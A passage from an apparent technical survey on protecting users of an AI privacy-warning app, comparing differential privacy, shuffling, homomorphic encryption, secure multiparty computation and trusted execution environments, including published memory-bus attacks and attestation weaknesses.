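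The protection is easy to calculate in the hardest case, where everyone's true answer is no, because every "yes" message is then false. Changing one person's true answer to yes raises the number of "yes" messages by about one, so a server that sees k of them has to tell whether k or k − 1 are false. The probabilities of these two outcomes differ by a factor of roughly 50/k, which stays within the limits for ε = 1 as long as k is between 19 and 130. The chance that k falls outside that range is less than one in a million, so the shuffled survey satisfies central DP with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Its standard error is 0.071 points, five times that of central noise but less than a thirteenth of that of randomised response at ε = 1.

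The users have to trust the shuffler not to collude with the server. If the two collude, the users have only their local guarantee of ε = 5.3. Shuffling also can't anonymise a message whose content identifies its sender. A model update with a million numbers might identify its sender, unlike a yes-or-no answer, so the update needs more noise.

| Method | What the server sees | Whom users must trust | Standard error in the survey |
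|---|---|---|---|
| Central DP | Every true answer | The server | 0.014 points |
| Local DP | Every answer, with noise | Nobody beyond their own phone | 0.96 points |
| Secure aggregation alone | The exact total | Enough other phones, and the identity registry if the server is malicious | None, but the total has no formal protection |
| Secure aggregation with noise shares | A noisy total | The same, and enough phones to add their noise | 0.014 points |
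| Shuffling | Anonymous answers, with a little noise | The shuffler | 0.071 points |

All the methods except central DP depend on the software on the phone, and in the warning app that software comes from the provider. Unless someone outside the company can check that the app adds the noise or the masks, users who want to trust nobody beyond their own phone must still trust the people who wrote the app.

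### Local and central noise in practice

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro made an early direct comparison in federated learning in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2022). They divided each of three datasets equally among four participants and ran Nasr and colleagues' membership inference attacks. With local DP, each participant clipped and noised its own training steps, at ε = 8.6. With central DP, the server clipped the updates and added noise to their average, at ε = 5.8. Both used δ = 10⁻⁵.

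The attack columns in the table give the percentage of membership guesses that were correct, where 50% is chance. For central DP, the researchers assumed the server was trustworthy, so they tested only attacks by participants.

| Dataset and defence | Model accuracy | Curious server | Malicious server | Curious participant | Malicious participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, none | 82% | 84% | 91% | 73% | 75% |
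| Photographs, local DP | 68% | 58% | 53% | 52% | 55% |
| Photographs, central DP | 69% | – | – | 58% | 52% |
| Purchases, none | 84% | 71% | 82% | 65% | 68% |
| Purchases, local DP | 65% | 51% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| Purchases, central DP | 70% | – | – | 53% | 55% |
| Hospital records, none | 56% | 65% | 71% | 62% | 66% |
| Hospital records, local DP | 48% | 55% | 59% | 56% | 58% |
| Hospital records, central DP | 45% | – | – | 54% | 52% |

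Both defences brought the attacks much closer to chance, but they lowered model accuracy by 8 to 19 points. Differences of a few points between attack results probably mean little. On the photographs with local DP, for example, the malicious server did worse than the curious one, even though it had more power.

Nasr and colleagues found that in groups of four with exact totals, participants who saw only the combined model still guessed correctly 62% to 75% of the time. The rows without a defence agree with this result.

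Local DP did about as well as central DP, despite the factor of √n, partly because the two guarantees protect different things. Here, local DP hides a single record within a participant's dataset, while central DP hides the participant's entire contribution, so Naseri and colleagues warn that the two values of ε are not comparable. Each participant also acted as a small trusted server for thousands of records. The √n penalty depends on how many parties add noise separately, and with only four it is a factor of 2. In the survey, 10,000 phones each protected a single answer. A group of hospitals resembles the experiment, while the warning app, with a few drafts on each phone, is much more like the survey.

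A separate experiment with handwritten digits tested resistance to sabotage, with 24 of 2,400 participants taking part in each round. With ε = 3 for both methods, the model reached 62% accuracy under local DP and 78% under central DP, compared with roughly 90% without either. This fits the expectation that local noise reduces accuracy more as the number of participants grows, though the two guarantees again covered different units.

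Protecting single records does not hide patterns across them, as in the earlier example of 300 drafts about an illness. Naseri and colleagues also tested property inference, in which an attacker tries to learn something about a participant's data as a whole. The participants trained a model to classify faces by gender, and the attacker tried to infer the race of the people in one participant's photographs. Local DP at ε = 10.7 made no significant difference to the attack's success. Central DP at ε = 8.1 reduced it only from 87% to 85%. At ε = 4.7, central DP cut the gender classifier's accuracy to 57%.

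### What Google's keyboard uses now

Gboard's earlier system combined secure aggregation with central noise. Daly, Xiao and colleagues described its replacement in 2026. The training program now adds central noise inside secure hardware, so the system uses neither pairwise masks nor local noise. Users have to trust the hardware and the published code instead of the server's operator.

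## Computing on encrypted or secret-shared data

If the warning app's model is too large for a phone, it has to run on the provider's server, which normally must read a draft to classify it. With homomorphic encryption (HE) or secure multiparty computation (SMPC), the provider can return the right category without learning the draft or the category. Both methods are far slower than ordinary computation, and neither limits what the recipient can infer from an answer.

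### One query through homomorphic encryption

A toy example shows how a server can compute on numbers it can't read. Suppose the app again counts how often "doctor" and "pain" appear in a draft, and finds 3 and 5. The provider's model gives 2 points for each "doctor" and 4 for each "pain", so the correct score is 26.

The phone picks a secret key, s = 7. To encrypt a number m, it picks a random number a and sends the pair (a, a·s + m). With 20 and 11 as the random numbers, it sends (20, 143) and (11, 82). The provider multiplies each pair by the matching weight and adds the results:

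2·(20, 143) + 4·(11, 82) = (84, 614).

The phone computes 614 − 84·7 and gets 26.

This version is easy to break, since dividing 143 by 20 reveals the key. Real schemes use long lists of very large numbers that wrap around, and they add a small random error to each encryption. Most systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and returns results with very small errors.

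Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, describe a division of work that would look like this in the app:

1. The phone generates a secret key, which it keeps, and evaluation keys, which it sends to the provider. The provider needs the evaluation keys to multiply and rearrange encrypted numbers but can't decrypt anything with them.
2. The phone turns the draft into lists of numbers, encrypts them and uploads them. The provider learns who sent the draft, when, and how long it is, unless the phone pads every draft to the same length.
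3. The provider runs the model. It can read its own weights, but every value that depends on the draft stays encrypted.
4. The provider returns the encrypted category and the phone decrypts it. Only the user learns the result.

The size of the evaluation keys can be a serious obstacle for a phone. Van Kenhove, Pohle and colleagues (2026) put them at between 40 MiB and 200 GiB per user in *MOZAIK*, a platform for analysing encrypted sensor data. The phone uploads them only once, but few people would send even ten gigabytes over a mobile connection to get a privacy warning.

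Fan, Chen and colleagues assume that the provider follows the protocol. A malicious provider can alter ciphertexts so that some computations fail, and Van Kenhove and colleagues warn that it may gradually learn about the data by observing which ones fail. An app that automatically retries after an error would reveal these failures to the provider. Cryptographic proofs of correct behaviour can prevent the attack, but they slow the computation considerably.

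The phone can also expose its secret key by sharing decrypted results. In the toy example, a provider that learns the score of 26 can compute (614 − 26)/84 = 7, which is the secret key. CKKS has a subtler form of this weakness, because the small error in a result can reveal information about the key. The app should therefore not send exact scores to the provider in a usage log.

### The same query through secure multiparty computation

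In SMPC, the phone splits each number into random shares and gives them to different servers. Suppose numbers wrap around at 100. The phone splits 3 into 41 and 62, and 5 into 88 and 17. Each server applies the weights to its own shares:

| | Share of 3 | Share of 5 | Weighted sum | After wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 41 | 88 | 434 | 34 |
| Server B | 62 | 17 | 192 | 92 |

The phone adds 34 and 92 and gets 126, which wraps to 26. Neither server learns anything from its own shares, because any draft could have produced them.

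Multiplying two secret numbers, x and y, is harder because the servers have to communicate. Van Kenhove and colleagues use a standard trick in which the servers already hold shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. The servers reveal d = x − a and e = y − b to each other, and then compute shares of

xy = de + db + ea + c.

With x = 3, y = 5, a = 10 and b = 4, this is −7 − 28 + 10 + 40 = 15. The servers learn nothing about x and y from the revealed values, −7 and 1, as long as they use a and b only once. But someone has to prepare these random numbers, and if a dealer who knows a colludes with either server, they can recover x.

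No single party holds a decryption key in this design. The protection comes from keeping the shares apart:

| Party | Under HE | Under SMPC with two servers |
|---|---|---|
| User | Holds the secret key, learns the category | Creates the shares, learns the category |
| Provider | Learns the sender, time and length | Holds one set of shares, learns the sender, time and length |
| Operator of the other server | Not needed | Holds the other set of shares, learns the time and length |
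| Provider and other operator together | Nothing more | The draft, the category and everything in between |

Systems differ in how many servers they use and what they assume about them. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses two servers, at most one of which is curious, and treats the model as public. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses three, any two of which could reconstruct the data, and also splits the model's weights into shares so that the operators can't copy it. MOZAIK also uses three servers and can tolerate one malicious server.

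If the provider hires the other operators, they all belong to the AI service chain. Local privacy then depends on these insiders not colluding, which HE doesn't require. MOZAIK at least lets users split the key to their stored data into three pieces and tie each piece to a particular analysis, dataset and group of servers. An honest server refuses to use its piece for anything else.

### Why transformers are expensive

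Most of the arithmetic in a transformer, the design behind current language models, consists of weighted sums like those above. Between these sums, the model applies functions that are not sums or products. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, needs exponentials and division, and normalisation needs square roots. Activation functions such as GELU leave large positive numbers almost unchanged and bring large negative ones close to zero.

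An HE server can only add, multiply and rearrange numbers, so it has to replace each of these functions with a polynomial. The wider the range of possible inputs, the more terms the polynomial needs. A few unusually large values therefore increase the computation for every number in the ciphertext, since the server can't identify the large ones.

Each multiplication in a sequence also uses up some of a ciphertext's limited capacity. When the capacity runs out, the server has to restore it with a slow operation called bootstrapping. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) needed 997 bootstraps for one pass through BERT-Base, a text model with about 110 million parameters, and 5,890 for Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion. In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), bootstrapping took 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds that each layer of Llama-3-8B needed per token.

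Designers can save computing time by using less precise polynomials. Fan, Chen and colleagues measured how much error each function in Llama-3-8B could tolerate and cut the average degree of the polynomials for its activation function from 64 to 23. This reduced the function's computing time from 0.36 to 0.15 seconds per layer. In an unencrypted test, the model predicted text about as well as it did with the more precise polynomials.

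SMPC servers can use simpler approximations. Dong and colleagues replace GELU with zero below −4, with the input itself above 3, and with two short polynomials in between. The servers must work out which range the input falls in without seeing it, and comparisons are difficult when masked numbers wrap around. For example, if numbers wrap around at 100 and the mask is 95, 3 becomes 98 and 8 becomes 3, so the larger number now looks smaller. The servers must correct for this without revealing whether a number wrapped, which takes extra messages and one-time keys.

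According to Ma and colleagues, these functions now account for most of the overhead of SMPC on graphics processors (GPUs), which compute weighted sums quickly. Their system combines the comparisons and runs language models 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as the best previous system of its kind, with 9% to 16% less communication.

### What a query costs

In 2023, Dong and colleagues were the first to run a 7-billion-parameter language model under SMPC, at roughly five minutes per token. Generation was somewhat faster in their detailed measurements, taking 200 seconds for one token after an eight-token prompt. The three servers exchanged 1.8 GB of data for that token, with a network delay of only 0.1 milliseconds between them. Independent organisations with servers in different cities would have much longer delays.

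*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) lists a time of about eight minutes per token for BumbleBee, a later system, on a model of the same size. BumbleBee is slower than PUMA but doesn't need a third server.

Recent progress has been faster for HE. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the running time of a published method for BERT-Base from 602 seconds on one A100 GPU to 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU by organising the work better. The table gives times for a 128-token input unless it states otherwise.

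| Source | Method | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | SMPC | BERT-Base | 3 CPU servers | 34 s |
| You, Yang and colleagues | HE | BERT-Base | 1 H100 GPU | 15 s |
| You, Yang and colleagues | HE | BERT-Base | 8 H100 GPUs | 4.9 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | HE | BERT-Base | 8 B200 GPUs | 8.8 s |
| Dong and colleagues | SMPC | LLaMA-7B | 3 CPU servers | 200 s (8-token input) |
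| Fan, Chen and colleagues | HE | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 GPU | 366 s |
| You, Yang and colleagues | HE | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 GPU | 95 s |
| You, Yang and colleagues | HE | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100 GPUs | 25 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | HE | Llama-3-8B | 8 B200 GPUs | 43 s |
| Yu and colleagues | HE | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 GPU | 97 s for each further token |

Without encryption, Jayashankar and colleagues measured 0.005 seconds for BERT-Base and 0.02 seconds for Llama-3-8B on a single B200 GPU. Homomorphic encryption took roughly 2,000 times as long on eight GPUs.

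Some published running times are averages over large batches. *MOAI* (2026) reports 2.36 minutes per input for BERT on a GPU, averaged over 256 inputs. A full batch would take about ten hours at that rate, so the average doesn't show how long one user would wait.

If the warning app used a model like BERT-Base, one H100 could check a draft in 15 seconds, or 5,760 drafts a day. Some users might wait that long before posting about an illness, but the provider would need a great many GPUs to serve millions of people. Jayashankar and colleagues consider such delays too long for most interactive services and suggest uses that don't need an immediate answer, such as a hospital sending genetic data to an outside company's disease-risk model.

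Generating text takes much more computation than choosing a category. A model produces one token at a time, and *CryptoGen* (2026) explains that a single token leaves most of a ciphertext empty. In Yu and colleagues' set-up, a ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, but a Llama-3-8B token needs only 4,096. They fill the rest with copies arranged to reduce later computation. Even then, they estimate 97 seconds per token, based on combined timings of the model's parts. At that rate, a 50-token suggestion for rewording a post would take about 80 minutes.

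### Training on hidden data

The provider in the example also wants to improve the model with users' drafts. Under HE or SMPC, it would have to train on the drafts without reading them, which is harder than answering queries. *AEGIS* (2026) describes how a server answering a query multiplies encrypted values by unencrypted weights in the linear layers. In training, the weights depend on private data after the first update, so they must be hidden too, and these multiplications then take much more computation.

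The amount of work is also much larger. At 15 seconds per draft, running 100,000 drafts through BERT-Base once would take one H100 more than 17 days, not counting the time to compute updates. Researchers therefore often train simpler models or do only part of the work under encryption. Van Kenhove and colleagues mention a system that trains logistic regression, a much simpler model, on data that people encrypt under different keys. Another system has an edge server train briefly on encrypted data, then has cloud servers continue the training on secret shares.

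If the provider receives the trained model in readable form, it has white-box access and can test whether a particular draft was in the training data, even though it never saw the drafts. If the model stays encrypted or in shares, the provider can't inspect it, but every later query also has to go through the slow computation.

### What the answers still reveal

These systems are meant to return the same answers as an ordinary model. Correctness is one of MOZAIK's stated goals, and PUMA generated the same tokens as the unprotected LLaMA-7B. You, Yang and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.035% in the final internal values of Llama-3-8B.

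The decrypted answers are accurate enough for a paying customer to run membership inference on them as usual. The tiny errors that CKKS introduces won't stop the attack, since even rounding scores to one decimal place barely weakened Shokri and colleagues' version.

Van Kenhove and colleagues explicitly exclude membership inference and model inversion from their threat model because they aim to protect the platform's users, not the model or its training data. Dong and colleagues state that PUMA can't prevent attacks that use the computation's results. These limits are reasonable for a cryptographic system, but a developer shouldn't advertise such a system as protecting the people whose posts trained the model.

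The model may leak too. Van Kenhove and colleagues note that HE doesn't hide the computation from whoever receives the result. In the toy example, the user knows that the inputs were 20 and 11 and that the provider returned 84. The only non-negative whole-number weights that satisfy 20w₁ + 11w₂ = 84 are 2 and 4, so the user learns the entire model from one query. Real systems need extra protection if the weights are secret.

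Encryption also makes suspicious queries harder to notice, because the provider can count a customer's queries but can't see that they are thousands of slight variations on one post. Encrypted queries are slow, however, which discourages large attacks. Shokri and colleagues' method of building reference data from scratch took about 4.7 million queries, which at 15 seconds each would occupy an H100 for more than two years. An attacker who already has a screenshot of the post and a collection of similar ones needs far fewer queries.

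#### The case for counting encryption as protection against outsiders

Löbner and colleagues rely partly on the argument that outsiders can't decrypt other people's results and so learn nothing from them. This is correct for someone who intercepts a user's connection, steals the provider's stored ciphertexts, or has their own account and wants to read another customer's answers, because none of these attackers has the right key.

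The argument covers users' drafts and results, but membership inference targets the data entities' posts. An attacker needs only their own results for this, and any customer can decrypt their own. Encryption would protect against every outsider if only the people whose data trained the model could query it. A hospital that trains a model on its own encrypted records and never lets anyone else query it comes close to this, but a public app doesn't.

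### Adding differential privacy to the output

Differential privacy (DP) can close this gap by adding noise that limits how much any one training post affects the answers. The noise has to go in before the customer decrypts, because a dishonest customer would remove a step that ran on their own phone. Under HE, the provider can add a random number to the encrypted result, which takes little computation. Under SMPC, each server can add noise to its share. If each server's noise is enough on its own to protect the result, a customer who colludes with one server can't remove all the noise.

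Adding noise to a single model's confidence score works badly. Without special training, nobody can rule out that one post changes the score from 0 to 1, so the noise must be large enough to hide a change of that size. At ε = 1, Laplace noise would have a standard deviation of 1.41 on a score that only runs from 0 to 1.

A better method is to divide the training posts among 100 models and let the models vote on whether a draft contains private information. Each post affects only one model, so it can change the count by at most one vote. If 90 models vote yes, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.41 votes to the count will practically never change the majority.

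But every answer uses up some of the privacy budget. The table shows what happens to that 90-vote majority if the provider wants a total of ε = 1 and uses the simple rule that the ε values of separate answers add up.

| Answers in total | ε per answer | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 votes | Practically zero |
| 10 | 0.1 | 14 votes | 0.9% |
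| 100 | 0.01 | 141 votes | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,414 votes | 48% |

Tighter accounting would improve these figures, but not enough for an app that answers millions of queries. The limit applies to all customers together, since an attacker could open many accounts or pool answers with others. Running 100 models under HE would also take 100 times as much H100 time, or 25 minutes per draft for models like BERT-Base.

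Adding the noise during training, as Google did with VaultGemma, avoids both problems, because further queries don't weaken the guarantee and the noise adds no overhead to encrypted queries. However, training takes longer and the model is less accurate. For the warning app, this is the more practical way to protect the data entities from customers, while HE or SMPC protects the users' drafts from the provider.

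## Insiders with physical access to the hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids the long delays of encrypted computation by letting the server decrypt the user's input and run the ordinary model on it where the operator's own software can't reach it. The protection then depends on hardware that the operator owns, and TEE manufacturers don't promise to stop an insider who has physical access to that hardware.

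### What the hardware promises

Most server TEEs protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Anyone who controls the hypervisor, the host software that starts virtual machines and gives them memory, can normally read everything inside them. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP prevent this. Intel's older SGX does the same for single programs.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes what the AMD version guarantees. The processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory, using a key that the hypervisor never has. It also detects if the hypervisor tries to swap, replay or move the encrypted data, and it can prove to a remote user which program it started. It doesn't guarantee that the program keeps running, since the operator can switch the machine off.

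A TEE also does not stop the program inside it from leaking data, for example by writing every draft to a log. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the service that runs Apple's larger AI models, therefore specifies servers without remote login or general-purpose logging.

### How a phone checks a server before sending data

If the warning app ran its model in a TEE, a query would go roughly like this:

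1. The server starts the classifier in a protected virtual machine. The processor computes a measurement, a short fingerprint of the software it loaded. Any change to the software gives a different fingerprint.
2. The classifier generates a pair of keys. The private key stays in protected memory.
3. The phone sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, its own security version and a short field that the classifier fills in, here with a fingerprint of the public key and the random number. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old report.
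4. The phone checks that the signature leads back to Intel or AMD through a chain of certificates, that the security version is recent and that the measurement is on a published list of approved programs.
5. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the draft with the public key. Only the classifier can decrypt it.

Apple's devices similarly encrypt a request only to servers whose measurements match a release in a public log. Apple can't remove an entry from this log without being detected. It also promises to publish the measured software within 90 days so that researchers can inspect it.

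The attestation report identifies a processor and a program but not their location. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that an operator can therefore produce a valid report from a machine in its own office. The missing location also makes the connection to the server less secure. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden describes a client that checks a genuine server but ends up encrypting its data to a compromised one (SC Media, *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026). The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp.

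### From processor to GPU

Large models run on GPUs, which have their own memory. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues studied how NVIDIA extends the protection to GPUs. The driver in the protected virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive keys to encrypt the data passing between them. The GPU also signs its own attestation report, using a key that NVIDIA burned into the chip.

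Data in the GPU's memory is unencrypted. The GPU's physical construction protects it, because the memory is sealed in the same package as the processor, and opening the package is likely to destroy the chip.

The GPU can't provide this protection alone, because the protected virtual machine configures it and all the data passes through that machine first. Someone who breaks into the virtual machine gets the drafts no matter how well the GPU works.

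Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the cost by running the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs:

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Generating text, 1 GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
| Generating text, 4 GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Generating text, 8 GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
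| Training, 8 GPUs | 10–13% |
| Generating text, 1 GPU, one common program as shipped | 35–39% |

The delay comes from encrypted communication, while the calculations themselves run as fast as before. Each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, which adds up if the software sends many small ones. In a test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling the commands into one reduced the factor to 1.04. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange large amounts of data.

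These losses are far smaller than those of homomorphic encryption, so a provider can practically protect every query with a TEE if the TEE keeps insiders out. Asad and Grunseid assumed that it does and measured only the speed.

### Recognising values without decrypting them

A server's main memory sits on separate modules that plug into the circuit board. In 2025, several teams showed that someone with access to the machine can place a small device, called an interposer, between a module and its slot and watch the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic. If the processor writes value v to address a under key K, the memory receives

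C = E(K, a, v).

The same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

Suppose the warning app stores the category of each draft at one fixed address, and an observer sees the ciphertexts 5C, 5C, E1, 5C and 91. They can't decrypt these, but they know that the first, second and fourth drafts had the same category. If they then submit their own draft about a hospital visit and 5C appears again, they learn that those three drafts were also "medical". Real ciphertexts are longer, but they repeat in the same way.

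Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers prevented this by mixing in a number that changes with every write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *Poster: TEE.fail* that manufacturers gave up such protections when they raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB for servers. The newer designs also lack freshness, the ability to tell whether data in memory is the latest version. An old ciphertext decrypts without error, so an attacker who can tamper with the traffic can make the processor use outdated values.

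| Attack | What the device does | Memory type | Protection it broke | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Reads traffic | DDR4 | Intel SGX | – |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Redirects memory addresses | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Reads traffic | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | Makes writes disappear | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 |

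The figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where some of its developers work. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of parts for the newest device, excluding labour. DDR5 is the memory in current servers. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the two DDR4 attacks on SGX concerned third-generation Xeon processors, while the TEE.fail attack extends to the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6. The attack also worked against AMD's Zen 5 processors, which have a feature that hides ciphertexts from the hypervisor but can't hide them from a device on the memory bus.

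Defenders of TEEs used to argue that such attacks needed expensive laboratory equipment. Chuang and colleagues cite an estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment behind an earlier attack, which Lee, Jung and colleagues described in 2020 in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. The attacker also needs control of the host software, which an operator already has.

Lee and colleagues exploited the fact that memory addresses travel unencrypted, so an observer can see which parts of memory a program uses. Better encryption of the data wouldn't fix this. If a text model looks up each word in a table, the addresses might reveal which words a draft contains.

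#### What a stolen signing key is worth

These attacks do the most damage when used against attestation. The values a processor writes while signing a report depend on the secret key, so someone who recognises them can work out the key. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's attestation keys from machines that Intel rated fully up to date.

With such a key, an attacker can sign a report on any computer, including one with no protection. In the warning app, the phone would find a valid signature and an approved measurement, then send the draft to a machine the attacker can read. A key taken from one tampered server can be used against customers of a service that has never used that server.

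The same forgery defeats GPU attestation without anyone breaking into a GPU. The protected virtual machine is supposed to check the GPU's report, and Intel's signature is the evidence that this virtual machine is genuine. Chuang and colleagues forged that signature, which let them present an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They ran a chat interface for a language model outside any protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

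De Meulemeester and colleagues reached a similar result without stealing a key. On Intel TDX, they gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted program, so the processor itself signed a false report. TDX's optional stronger mode prevents tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but it didn't prevent this forgery.

### Why Intel and AMD won't fix it

Intel responded to TEE.fail by repeating that such attacks are out of scope. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against tampering or replay. It said the optional integrity mode partly defends against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it also considers such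 attacks out of scope.

Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors through microcode, the low-level software it can update after sale, so servers now in use will probably stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

Asad and colleagues think the attacks confirm that the manufacturers chose the right limits for their threat model, which treats a cloud company as trusted to guard the building but untrusted as the operator of the software. This suits a bank that mainly worries about a hacker taking over the hypervisor or an administrator logging in from another country.

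Chuang and colleagues object that many services adopted TEEs so that users wouldn't have to trust the operator at all. De Meulemeester and colleagues likewise describe confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider. The two sides agree about what the hardware can do, but disagree about whether customers who were promised protection from the provider could have known that it excluded attacks by people with physical access to the servers.

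According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model includes an attacker with physical access who taps the link between the processor and the GPU, but excludes attacks such as opening the chip package. The GPU also relies on an Intel or AMD processor, and both companies exclude taps on the memory bus from their threat models. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's documents would therefore overestimate the system's protection against physical attacks.

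For the warning app's insiders, the result looks like this:

| Insider | Does the TEE keep drafts from them? |
|---|---|
| Employee who can read the server's logs | Yes, if the approved program doesn't log drafts |
| Administrator who controls the host software remotely | Yes, unless the processor has an exploitable flaw |
| Developer who writes the classifier | Only if someone independent inspects the published program |
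| Technician who can reach the running server | No |

A TEE can therefore provide local privacy against remote administrators but fail against someone in the server room. The second row also has a caveat, because researchers keep finding flaws that attackers can exploit without physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack that lets a malicious hypervisor read SEV-SNP memory or forge reports. With *SKYFALL*, privileged software can recover a protected virtual machine's data from the processor's cache. AMD gave the SKYFALL flaw a CVE number, the standard label for a security defect, whereas Intel declined to issue one for WireTap and Battering RAM.

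The phone can guard against ordinary flaws by refusing servers whose security version is too old. That check wouldn't stop the attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which used software alone to extract the secret behind attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Anyone who holds that secret can forge attestation reports, so a careful service would refuse all Milan processors.

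### Proving where a machine stands

If a server is safe only in a guarded building, the phone should check that it is in one. Rezabek and colleagues combine the processor's report with a second report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records what software the machine started. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the verifier checks that both reports describe the same machine. This prevents an operator from using the cloud company's certificate for a genuine Intel server in its own office.

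*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler method. The organisation that owns the machines signs a certificate for each processor's unique number, and the phone compares the certificate with the number in the attestation evidence. The check takes about five milliseconds, compared with 300 to 550 for a TPM report. It also works against an attacker who has extracted a key from their own server, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that server's number. AMD already offers cloud companies a signing key that identifies them, and Intel lets owners certify their machines, but each system covers only its maker's processors.

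All these methods shift trust to whoever controls physical access to the hardware. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company wouldn't attack its customers' machines because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. That reasoning is plausible for the company as a whole, but it hardly applies to a technician who has taken a bribe. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians and contractors, tampering during delivery, and access under legal compulsion as ways to install a device, which takes only one short visit.

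The benefit of proof of location for the warning app depends on who owns the servers. If the provider rents them from a cloud company, the proof stops the provider from secretly moving the service to a machine it can tamper with, but users still have to trust the cloud company's staff. If the provider owns the data centre, it certifies itself, and users are no better protected from its technicians. Neither arrangement gives full local privacy, because the people who guard the building belong to the AI service chain.

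### Inspecting the machines and scattering the requests

Unlike Intel's and AMD's threat models, Apple's threat model for Private Cloud Compute includes a skilled attacker with physical access to a server. Apple assumes this attacker might extract data from a running machine, and tries to make the attack hard to carry out unnoticed and of little use for targeting a specific person.

Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it and activating a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. The server gets a certificate only after these checks, and users' devices refuse to send data to a server without one. This should catch hardware that someone planted during delivery. Once the server is certified, users depend on the tamper switch and on Apple acting when it goes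 off.

For the second aim, Apple uses what it calls target diffusion, which keeps an attacker from steering one person's requests to a tampered server:

- The request carries no information that identifies the user. A single-use credential shows that the sender is entitled to use the service without revealing who they are.
- Another company relays the request and hides the sender's internet address from Apple.
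- Apple's load balancer, which distributes the work, offers the device a small group of servers without knowing whose device it is.
- The device encrypts the request so that only that group can read it.

An attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to steer requests by internet address. In *PCC* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits considered this approach new to machine learning and noted that it reduces the effect of hardware leaks.

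It doesn't make a tampered server harmless, however. Suppose a service has 1,000 servers and a device encrypts each request to ten of them, chosen at random. If an attacker controls one server, it can read any given request with a probability of 1%. For someone who sends 300 requests, the chance that it can read at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

An attacker who compromises a machine can't choose whose requests it receives and usually won't know who sent them. But the text of a request can identify its sender, as when a draft mentions its author's name, employer and illness. Target diffusion therefore protects a specific target, such as a journalist, better than it protects the public from an attacker who will read any request.

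### The threat models of deployed services

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 with much the same aim as Apple's service. In its technical brief, Google says user data should not be available to anyone other than the user. The system's ordinary processors use an AMD-based TEE that isolates memory from the host. Large language models run on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, on a hardened platform that Google describes as "comparable to a typical TEE".

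AMD's threat model excludes physical attacks, so Google's own security has to keep attackers away from the AMD machines. Google both makes and operates the TPUs, so users have no separate manufacturer to rely on. Google commissioned an outside review from NCC Group (2025), which spent 100 person-days on the program. The review covered the overall design and the TPU platform, but not the AMD SEV-SNP platform.

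Apple likewise designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the service when it introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, which is one reason the public log and the outside observer matter. Even then, other companies helped with physical security. An audit report from Apple (2026) lists Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC as providers of physical security for the system that prepares the servers for use.

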